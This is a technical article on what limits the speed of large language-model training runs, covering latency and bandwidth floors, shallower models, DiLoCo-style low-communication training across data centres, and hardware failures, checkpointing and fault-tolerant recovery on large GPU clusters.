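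Tensor parallelism splits the weights instead of the tokens, but the blocks of weights have a minimum practical size too. If each chip holds a *d* × *d* block, its arithmetic grows as *d*² and the partial results it exchanges grow only as *d*, so smaller blocks require more communication per operation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a server of eight H100s, connected to other servers by the common InfiniBand network, needs a block about 26,400 wide for communication to keep up with arithmetic.

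### Two limits on large runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built these effects into a model of a whole training run. They represent the network as a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each, the operation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in a real language model. For a run of a given size, their program searches every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that finishes within three months. They assume 20 training tokens per weight and a batch of about four million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, increasing as the sixth root of a run's total computation.

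The first limit is the size of training run above which GPU utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For standard models, without experts, this is about 3 × 10^28 operations on A100s and 2 × 10^28 on H100s. The limit is lower for the H100 because it does arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, but its memory and network are only about twice as fast. A lab could train a larger model in three months, but would need disproportionately more GPUs.

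The second limit is about 2 × 10^31 operations. A training run larger than this cannot finish in three months with any number of GPUs, because each multiplication and message takes a minimum time, called latency.

Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same work, reports that the batch-size law from Zhang and colleagues raises the first limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30. With DeepSeek's even steeper 2024 law, the limit would be about 3 × 10^33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

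These limits apply to runs of three months, and they are well above the compute used for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which was under 10^26 operations. Shorter runs have lower limits. In a simplified version of the model, where the ratio of batch size to layers stays constant, both limits are proportional to the square of the time allowed. A lab that wanted to finish in one week would reach the first limit at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, close to the size of current runs.

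Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model is optimistic because it leaves out hardware failures and some of the work in a real network. It also assumes that each GPU's connection is as fast in a huge cluster as in a small one. *MoFa* (2025), a model for planning training runs, instead multiplies network speeds measured on small clusters by a factor that allows for slower communication on large ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simplified formulas could misestimate the size of the run by a factor of 10 to 100, which corresponds to a factor of about 3 to 10 in time for a run of fixed size.

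### The six-hour latency floor

The latency limit is simple to derive. Each layer has two multiplications, and a step has to go through all the layers forwards and then backwards. That makes four multiplications per layer that must happen one after another. If each one takes at least some minimum time, including the exchange that follows it, a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency. The time available for a step is the length of the run divided by the number of steps, so

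> 4 × layers × latency ≤ run time × batch size ÷ training tokens

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a latency of 9 microseconds, about half from the multiplication and half from the network. Epoch AI's example assumes 120 layers, a batch of four million tokens and a run of three months. The largest model that satisfies the inequality then has about 400 trillion weights, and training it on 20 tokens per weight would take about 2 × 10^31 operations.

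Once a lab has chosen its model, the same inequality gives a minimum run time. A model with 10^12 weights, 120 layers and 20 trillion training tokens needs five million steps at four million tokens per batch. Each step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.32 milliseconds, so the run takes at least six hours.

Those steps would be very short. The run needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so finishing in six hours would require more than five million H100s running at peak speed. The GPUs could not reach that speed because they would spend much of each step waiting for messages. According to the model, latency starts to reduce utilization in any run shorter than three times the absolute minimum, or 18 hours in this case.

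The 9-microsecond figure is fairly optimistic. DeepSeek's engineers measured 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds to send a single 64-byte message over InfiniBand, and combining results across a group usually takes several messages in a row. Epoch AI notes that with a common method the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, although a different network layout could avoid this.

### Why bandwidth is the limit first

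Memory and network bandwidth would slow this run long before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give the largest cluster that can train a model without a serious loss of utilization, assuming the GPUs overlap communication with arithmetic. The table applies these formulas to the trillion-weight model, with the GPUs at peak speed. The second column uses the 20% critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues, about 32 million tokens, and increases the data by 20%.

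| | Batch of 4 million tokens | Batch of 32 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 million | 760,000 |
| Minimum time from latency | 6 hours | 55 minutes |
| Shortest time at high utilization | 8.7 days | 1.3 days |
| H100s for that time | 160,000 | 1.3 million |

With the smaller batch, the bandwidth limit is about 35 times as long as the latency limit. A cluster of 160,000 GPUs already divides the work into the smallest pieces its memory and network can support.

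Adding GPUs can still speed up training when bandwidth is the bottleneck, because each one has its own memory and network connection, but it makes no difference once latency is the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in the bandwidth-limited case, utilization typically falls as the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Eight times as many GPUs would then train the model four to five times as fast. At that rate, cutting training time from 8.7 days to six hours would take roughly 20 to 30 million GPUs.

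Larger batches help with both limits because they reduce the number of steps and give each step more tokens to divide among the GPUs. An eightfold larger batch therefore shortens both times by a factor of more than six, even though it requires more training data.

### Step times and utilization in real runs

Steps in real runs are thousands of times longer than the latency floor. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so the formula gives a minimum of 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured step was about 9,000 times as long. DeepSeek used only 2,048 GPUs to process about 63 million tokens per step, or roughly 31,000 tokens per GPU, so its steps consisted mostly of useful work. The run was limited by its number of chips, and a larger cluster could have shortened the steps considerably.

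Published utilization figures vary a lot:

| Model | GPUs | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1, mid-sized models | 4 H100s | about 50% |
| EngGPT2 | up to 512 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% or 44% |
| Beam | B300s | 21% |

The two DeepSeek-V3 figures come from the same run. The higher one counts some attention arithmetic that a language model can skip, because a token never attends to later tokens. Both figures are relative to the GPU's peak speed at 16-bit precision, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the peak is twice as high. The higher figure would be about 22% of the 8-bit peak.

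*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection with 501 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Utilization was 21% during steady training and 18% including the warm-up after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar average over a run of about 23 days. The 40% utilization used in the earlier example of a run with 10^26 operations is therefore high compared with some recent runs. Halving it would double the length of a chip-limited run.

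Small models can also have low utilization, for a different reason. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models that were all trained on the same four GPUs. The mid-sized models reached about 50% utilization, but the smallest ones had much lower utilization because they needed so little arithmetic per step that launching operations, synchronizing the GPUs and moving data took up a much larger share of the time. Spreading a large model over too many chips causes a similar problem, since each chip then has little arithmetic to do per step.

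The best recent evidence on very short steps comes from *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which describes a way to split a model across groups of 64 GPUs without pipeline stages. Its developers trained a model, Internal-2T, with a fixed batch of 12,288 sequences, or about 100 million tokens. Doubling the number of GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 raised the total speed from 7.1 × 10^18 to 13.0 × 10^18 operations a second, which is 92% of a perfect doubling, and shortened each step by about 45%. When they instead tripled both the GPUs and the batch, from 4,096 to 12,288, efficiency was 98%.

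Each GPU in the larger cluster processed a single sequence per step, so the developers could not add more copies of the model without splitting sequences or enlarging the batch. If the model uses about 49 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, each step took around 2.3 seconds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took at least 350,000 steps, and at that pace 350,000 steps would take about nine days.

### Faster chips and faster links

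The speed in that experiment was 1,060 trillion operations a second per GPU, slightly more than the theoretical peak of an H100 at 16-bit precision. Faster chips shorten a step when arithmetic is the bottleneck. But they also finish their arithmetic sooner, so unless memory and networks improve at the same rate, the lab reaches the bandwidth limit with fewer chips.

Much of the recent progress has come from connecting more GPUs with fast links. In DeepSeek's H800 servers, eight GPUs could exchange data at about 160 gigabytes a second in practice, but data moved between servers at only about 40. Because of this gap, the engineers avoided tensor parallelism, sent tokens to experts at 8-bit precision to halve the traffic, and restricted each token's eight experts to at most four servers. Even so, up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units handled communication instead of training.

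Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs at up to 900 gigabytes a second each. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that one exchange of tokens between experts would take 6.7 microseconds on it, compared with about 120 microseconds at 50 gigabytes a second. Their estimate was for a finished model answering users, and they did not test it, but training involves the same type of exchange.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to H100 clusters. The limits are for efficient three-month runs of standard networks:

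| Hardware | Limit in operations |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast server-type links between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |

Improving only bandwidth or only latency soon leaves the other as the bottleneck. Network bandwidth has increased greatly, but Epoch AI found that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017. A tenfold reduction would bring latency to within a few times the delay of reading from a GPU's own memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard that reduction as about the best possible without a very different technology.

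### Shallower models

A lab could also shorten its steps by building the model with fewer, wider layers. Both limits for the trillion-weight model are proportional to the number of layers, so reducing the layers from 120 to 60 would cut the latency floor from six hours to three, and the shortest efficient run from 8.7 days to about 4.3. Wider layers also have larger matrices, which the lab can split among more chips. Conversely, *DepthBench* (2026) found that making models with 400 million weights deeper without adding weights led to smaller matrix multiplications and sharply higher GPU-hours.

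Current models are shallower than the example. Beam has 52 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61, partly because experts add weights without adding depth. With 52 layers, the six-hour minimum would fall to 2.6 hours.

The evidence on how using fewer layers affects loss is mixed. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that most large models are too deep. They trained 30 models with up to seven billion weights. At the largest size, a network with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, while a narrower one with 64 layers and slightly fewer weights reached 2.417. If this holds for larger models, labs could use shallower, wider networks to get both shorter steps and lower loss.

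However, Fahim and Karim used one learning rate for every shape and trained each model only once. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best learning rate changes with depth under the usual rules for setting up a network, so experiments that use a single rate put deep models at a disadvantage. Dey, Zhang and colleagues developed rules that keep the best settings the same at every depth, and tested them on models with about 1.5 billion weights. A 179-layer model's loss was 0.084 higher than a 32-layer model's under the usual rules but only 0.044 higher under the new ones, so poor settings caused about half of the apparent harm from depth.

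Both studies mostly show that very deep models are wasteful, but they don't establish how few layers a lab can use. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) addresses this more directly. It finds that part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. Halving the number of layers would double that part of the loss, although extra width could offset some of the increase.

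Changing how depth grows with model size would also help little, because developers were already adding width much faster than depth. Fahim and Karim's results imply that the best depth increases only 1.7-fold when computation increases 100-fold. For the same increase in computation, depth grows about 1.9-fold across the models behind the Chinchilla study, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used to estimate normal practice.

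The best depth probably depends on how much a lab values speed. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) studied small models that had to answer within a time limit. Deeper models were more accurate for a given number of weights, but each time limit had its own best depth. This was 12 layers for a three-second limit and generally increased with longer limits. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the training time of a frontier model, but the same reasoning suggests that a lab with a tight deadline should use a shallower network and accept a slightly higher loss.

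## Training with less frequent synchronization

Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients at every step, so every copy of the model must wait for the slowest copy and the slowest network link. A lab can avoid most of this waiting by letting each copy train on its own for many steps before the copies synchronize. It can then train one model across several data centres, even if the links between them are slow.

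The idea of synchronizing less often is decades old. The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced at Google DeepMind.

### How DiLoCo works

The chips form several groups, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. A run repeats this round:

1. All groups start with the same weights.
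2. Each group takes H training steps on its own data, usually with AdamW, without contacting the other groups. H is often between 30 and 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. This net change is called the outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared weights, and every group copies the result.

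Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00 and four groups move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. Subtracting the average decrease of 0.09 gives 0.91, the average of the four new weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, it can end up below 0.91.

### How much traffic it saves

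If training stops during each exchange, the average time per step is

> step time + exchange time ÷ H

The 4-terabyte exchange in the earlier trillion-weight example takes 80 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes a second between data centres. The table uses an assumed time of two seconds for the rest of each step.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Exchange time per step | Total time per step | Share of time spent waiting |
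|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds | 82 seconds | 98% |
| 30 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.16 | 2.16 | 7% |

The total traffic between groups falls by a factor of H, but the required link speed can't always fall by as much. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits a second between sites, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 72. The reduction is only about tenfold, probably because an ordinary run can overlap much of each exchange with computation, while DiLoCo's occasional exchange takes too long to overlap in the same way.

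### More groups or more steps

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 ordinary steps, they trained it for 64,000 more with eight groups and H = 500. They compared this with ordinary training from the same starting point and measured time in serial steps.

| Method | Relative time | Relative data and computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
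| Batch eight times as large | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

With perplexity converted to loss, DiLoCo achieved about 79% of the improvement from taking eight times as many steps, in an eighth of the time. The larger batch achieved about 60%, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the team tuned the outer optimizer and left the inner optimizer's settings unchanged.

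Adding more groups soon stopped helping. When each group took the same number of steps, perplexity was 15.18 with four groups, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. The run with 64 groups used eight times as much computation as the run with eight times as many steps, but had a higher perplexity. As with very large batches, processing more data in parallel helped less than taking more steps in series.

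The averaging may be part of the reason. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) found that the outer gradients of different groups are almost perpendicular. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√M as long as each one, so with 16 groups it is a quarter as long. Most of what each group does in a round therefore cancels out. The team compensates by averaging the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, which helped noticeably with 16 groups. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise treats poorer aggregation as the tradeoff for DiLoCo's reduced communication.

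Longer intervals between exchanges also make the model slightly worse. In the 2023 experiments, raising the interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity by 2.9%. Charles and colleagues found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models.

### Loss as models grow

Charles and colleagues also tested whether DiLoCo still matches the performance of data parallelism as models grow. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four or eight groups and H = 30. For every combination they searched over batch sizes, learning rates and outer learning rates, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models with four and ten billion weights. Both methods used AdamW and the same total amount of data, normally about 20 tokens per weight.

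| Model weights | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

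With two groups, DiLoCo did slightly worse than data parallelism in small models and slightly better in models with 2.4 billion weights or more. With four groups, its loss was 2.0% higher than data parallelism's in the smallest model and about 0.3% higher at 2.4 billion weights. The gap stayed at about 0.3% up to ten billion, so the study doesn't show that it would disappear in a frontier model.

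DiLoCo's wins at ten billion weights also depend on how its settings were chosen. With one group, its loss was 0.004 lower than data parallelism's when the settings came from a joint fit across all numbers of groups. With settings from a separate fit, its loss was 2.103, 0.013 higher than data parallelism's.

### Larger batches

The batch-size results matter more for the length of a run. According to the study's fitted laws, the best total batch size for the 2.4-billion-weight model is about 2.4 times that of data parallelism with two groups, 3.3 times with four, and 3.5 times with eight. For the same amount of data, the two-group batch size requires 59% fewer serial steps, and the two-group runs had about the same loss as data parallelism.

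The laws predict that this advantage grows with model size, to 3.2 times for two groups and 4.6 times for four at ten billion weights. The prediction depends partly on the baseline, data parallelism, whose best batch size in the study grows only as the 0.28 power of the amount of data, compared with 0.57 in Schaipp's law. If Schaipp's exponent is more accurate, data parallelism would not fall behind in this way.

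Running DiLoCo with only one group helps separate the effect of the outer optimizer from that of less frequent communication. The chips still combine their gradients at every step, and every 30 steps the outer optimizer applies momentum to the net change in the weights. This single-group version had a lower loss than data parallelism at every model size. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size had little effect on its loss, while data parallelism became much worse. The tolerance for large batches therefore seems to come at least partly from the outer optimizer, which a lab could use in a single cluster to train with larger batches and fewer serial steps. But Charles and colleagues did not compare single-group DiLoCo with Muon or Shampoo, which also do better than AdamW at large batch sizes.

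### Removing the remaining waits

In the original DiLoCo, all groups stop training during an exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges them at different times. Groups keep training while a piece is in transit and receive the combined version a few steps later. This spreads the same total traffic evenly across steps. In the trillion-weight example with H = 100, each step's share of the exchange takes 0.8 seconds, which fits within a two-second step.

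Groups must still train at the same pace, so fast ones wait for slow ones. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, combines them with more weight on groups that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result. If one group fails, the others can continue.

Decoupled DiLoCo tested this on eight groups of Google's TPU chips spanning two generations. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, even before the experimenters added further variation. When every exchange waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Removing the wait raised this to 100%, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4 because the program often combined changes from only one group. Adding a short grace period while the chips were busy anyway raised the score to 55.3 and kept the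 chips fully occupied.

Models trained using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups scored close to those trained with data parallelism. At nine billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2. It scored lower on vision at all three model sizes compared, by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives up exact agreement between groups, which mix their weights only approximately and partly in the background. This keeps the chips busier. The results were comparable to those of ordinary DiLoCo, and in some cases nearly identical.

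### Training across data centres

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in four US regions, connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At 16 bits per weight, sending the whole model once over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds. Sending one of 24 pieces takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the paper reports that each exchange fitted within a single training step.

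The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre. Douillard says it was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training, meaning data parallelism over the same slow links. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a lab planning a large run would arrange for faster connections. The result shows that distance need not slow a run down, but it is no evidence that several sites are faster than one with the same number of chips.

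Others have trained larger models over the internet. In 2026, Lidin and colleagues pretrained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, with participants who did not have to trust each other. Covenant-72B is still far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Whether runs finish sooner

DiLoCo saves little time within one well-connected cluster, because groups there spend little time waiting for each other. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model with 1,000 GPUs per copy, combining gradients took 0.08 seconds, or 4% of a two-second step. DiLoCo also does not lower the latency floor for each step, because each group must still take its own steps in order and the chips within it must still exchange partial results in every layer.

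Charles and colleagues report that DiLoCo shortens training in almost all settings, even with fast links between sites. But they calculated the training times from a formula that assumes the number of chips doubles whenever the batch size does. On fast networks, training is shorter mainly because it takes fewer, larger steps with more chips.

Decoupled DiLoCo came closer to a direct test. It trained a model with two billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with four groups and adding more for half of the total computation. All runs used the same total computation.

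| Groups while extra chips were available | Relative training time | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no extra chips) | 1.00 | none |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.09% |
| 6 | 0.83 | −0.01% |
| 8 | 0.75 | +0.08% |
| 16 | 0.62 | +0.23% |

These times match perfect scaling. With four times as many chips for half of the computation, the best possible time is ½ + ½ ÷ 4, or 0.625 of the original. So DiLoCo reached nearly the same loss sooner by using more chips. Data parallelism with the same pattern of batch sizes also reached nearly the same loss as before, with a rise of 0.07% in the largest case. The team estimated that it would take 0.80 of the original time, because of slow links and the delay in adding new chips to the run. A lab with all its chips in one fast cluster would avoid most of those delays without DiLoCo.

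*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar validation loss in substantially less time with FlexDeMo, a related method that reduces how much data chips exchange. Like SCAPE, FlexDeMo shortens training when communication was slowing it down. None of these studies timed DiLoCo against well-tuned data parallelism on the same chips in a single fast cluster, a comparison that would show whether DiLoCo lowers the minimum length of a run.

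For a chip-limited lab, the main benefit is that it can combine its sites. The earlier run of 10^26 operations took 129 days on 25,000 chips and 32 days on 100,000. Suppose the lab has four sites with 25,000 chips each. If the 0.3% loss penalty for four groups holds at this scale, the power law from Charles and colleagues implies that offsetting it takes about 6% more computation, so the run takes 34 days. With eight sites, the 1.1% penalty measured at 2.4 billion weights implies about 25% more computation, so the run takes 20 days instead of the ideal 16. The penalty for eight groups was still shrinking as models grew, so it could be smaller for this run, but no one has measured it in a model anywhere near this size.

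## Hardware failures and recovery time

Most of the examples so far assumed an effective training time of about 90%, whatever the size of the cluster. In practice, this percentage falls as a lab adds chips, because in ordinary data parallelism one failed chip stops all the others, and a bigger cluster has more chips that can fail.

### Failure rate and cluster size

Suppose a GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, or a little less than every six years. If failures are independent, 1,000 such GPUs have one failure between them every 50 hours. In general,

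> mean time between failures = mean time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

With these GPUs, a run on 16,000 chips fails every 3.1 hours, and a run on 100,000 chips fails every 30 minutes.

Records from real clusters fit this rule well. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. The rule predicts 8.9 hours for the 1,024-GPU jobs, based on the eight-GPU figure.

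The failure rate of a single chip is harder to predict. In the larger cluster, it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. The average was 6.5, compared with 2.34 in the smaller cluster. With eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes at the larger cluster's average rate, or every 49 minutes at the smaller cluster's.

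### Interruptions in Meta's large runs

The best-known record of failures in a large run comes from Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Over 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the largest version had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. *MoFa* attributes more than half of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, with the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory a notable cause. Foreman (2026) notes in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that software recovered from 99% of the failures automatically. About 90% of the total time was effective training time, so each interruption took up about 17 minutes on average.

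Meta has since reduced both the failure rate and the recovery time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Effective training time was 95 to 97%, which works out to 5 to 8 minutes lost per interruption.

GPU memory caused 22.9% of these interruptions, and devices on the PCIe links inside each server caused 18.0%. GPU arithmetic errors used to be the leading cause, but Meta cut their share to 7.4% by quickly removing faulty GPUs. PCIe problems were negligible in the previous version of the job and became common partly because of a bug in the storage drives' firmware. A lab can lower the failure rate of its chips, but new hardware and software keep bringing new faults.

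### How often to save a checkpoint

To avoid starting over after a failure, the program regularly saves a checkpoint. This is a copy of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the run's place in the data. When a machine fails, the program replaces it, loads the last checkpoint on every chip, and repeats the steps completed since that checkpoint.

Let *c* be the time training stops for each save, *t* the time between saves, *M* the mean time between failures, and *R* the time needed to restart. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys *t*/2 of work. The share of time lost is then approximately

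> c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

Frequent saves increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is smallest when its derivative with respect to *t*, which is −c/t² + 1/(2M), equals zero. That gives

> best interval = √(2 × c × M)

At this interval, saving and repeated work take equal time, and together they take up a fraction √(2c/M) of the run. The restart time *R* does not affect the choice of interval. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the same formula and traces it to a 1974 paper by Young.

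The table uses Epoch AI's estimate, based on Llama 3, of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The shorter save time is also Epoch AI's figure and assumes writing Llama 3's 4.86 terabytes to storage at 2 terabytes a second. The longer save time is close to the 23.6 seconds that Foreman measured for a much smaller model on a supercomputer with slower storage.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to 10-minute restarts |
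|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 2.4 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 24 seconds | 12 minutes | 6.5% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 5.2% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 24 seconds | 4.9 minutes | 16% | 33% |

The time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work grows only as the square root of the number of chips, while the time lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to it, so restarts account for most of the lost time in a large enough cluster.

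The formula assumes that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures. *MoFa* gives a version that allows for longer ones:

> best interval = √(c² + 2c(M − R)) − c

For the last row of the table, this shortens the interval from 4.9 to 3.6 minutes.

Engineers can also shorten the pause in training for each save. One way is to copy the checkpoint into ordinary memory and write it to storage while training continues. This cut the pause in Foreman's example from 23.6 to 5.4 seconds, though an early version crashed the job because the writes competed with training traffic on the network. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, instead keeps the copies on other machines, far enough away that a shared failure is unlikely. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that saving after every step this way slows training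 by less than 0.9%. A failure then destroys at most one or two steps of work, and nearly all the remaining lost time comes from restarting.

### Finding the fault and restarting

A restart can't begin until the software detects the failure and finds the machine responsible. Wan and colleagues recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. When a failure produced a clear error message, detection took about a minute and finding the machine took another 2 to 15 minutes. More than 10% of incidents produced no such message, and the job usually hung. Engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one of these hangs by hand.

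When quick tests fail to identify a faulty machine, ByteDance's ByteRobust system saves time by removing the whole group of suspect machines and continuing. It also keeps pre-checked spare servers ready and installs code changes during restarts that failures have already forced. Combining updates with these restarts helps because deliberate changes to code or data caused 17.3% of all incidents. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, spare servers and in-place code updates each made recovery up to about 11 times as fast.

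With ByteRobust, a job on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% effective training time over three months. Ten times as many chips would fail about ten times as often, so if each failure took up as much time as before, failures would take up about 30% of the run rather than 3%.

Detecting a failure can take longer than the rest of the recovery if the timeout is badly chosen. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) deliberately crashed one of eight GPU processes in several types of distributed training. In six of the eight set-ups, all training stopped, and the surviving processes took about 600 seconds to detect the crash, the default timeout in PyTorch, the software they used. Lowering the timeout to 30 seconds cut the detection time to 30 seconds.

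Aljbab and Barrak also compared ways of saving the model's state. With ordinary data parallelism and a small model, saving checkpoints to disk slowed training by 0.5%, and reloading them took about 0.16 seconds. Keeping copies in another machine's memory slowed training by 3.8%, and reloading took 0.02 seconds. Saving to disk therefore gave the shorter run unless failures came every few seconds. A third method saves only when the system gets warning of a failure. It adds no regular overhead, but it needed about 0.9 seconds' notice, so it can't protect against a sudden crash.

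The ranking of these methods may not hold on a large cluster. All the tests ran on eight old V100 GPUs, and the researchers observed recovery directly in only 10 of the 133 workable combinations they reported. For most of the rest, they used the hardware's speed to estimate reload time. The overhead of keeping copies in memory ranged from 3.7% to 176% across types of training, so a lab would have to measure it again on its own system. The result about timeouts is more general because it comes from the software, not the size of the cluster.

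Restarting also takes longer on more chips. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. A normal training step took about 20 seconds, but the first step after a restart took several minutes because the program had to compile code and load data. Finding replacement GPUs could take another five minutes, but keeping a few in reserve removed most of that delay. Even after work to shorten restarts, a full restart on about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes.

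### Letting the other copies continue

Data parallelism can avoid most of the wait, because each copy of the model holds everything a failed copy needs to recover. Salpekar and colleagues built a system in which a failure stops only the copy that uses the broken machine, while the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. Google has said that its Gemini training also continues with fewer chips after a local failure, but it has given few details.

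When the failed copy is ready to return, the system proceeds as follows:

1. The healthy copies begin the next step as usual.
2. The returning copy uses that time to fetch the latest weights and optimizer state from them over the servers' ordinary network.
3. At the end of the step, the healthy copies contribute their gradients and the returning copy contributes zeros.
4. Every copy applies the same combined update, so all of them now have the same weights.

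Nvidia's standard communication library requires a fixed list of participants, and changing the list normally means restarting every machine. For exchanges between copies of the model, Meta replaced it with a system in which the servers' CPUs track which copies are healthy, while the GPUs still move the gradients. In small tests, these exchanges were almost as fast as with the standard library.

The paper estimates the benefit for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops everything for 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes are productive, so effective training time is 44%. With the new system and 12 copies, training stops for 3 minutes and then runs on 11 copies for 7 minutes. The calculation is

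> (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%. The printed fraction must be an error, since 11 of the 12 copies are working.

The measured evidence comes from a single test on about 98,000 H100s. The team trained a model with several trillion weights as 12 copies, each on 8,192 GPUs, spread over four buildings, and deliberately killed one copy. Training stopped for about three minutes. Later, the step in which the copy rejoined took about 100 seconds longer than normal. The total stall was about 4 minutes 40 seconds, which would give an effective training time of 72% in the same calculation.

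The team traced 90 seconds of the stall to a bug and to a feature that smooths out changes in power use. It had since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay from the power feature, but had not repeated the test at full scale. Subtracting those 90 seconds gives the three minutes in the estimate.

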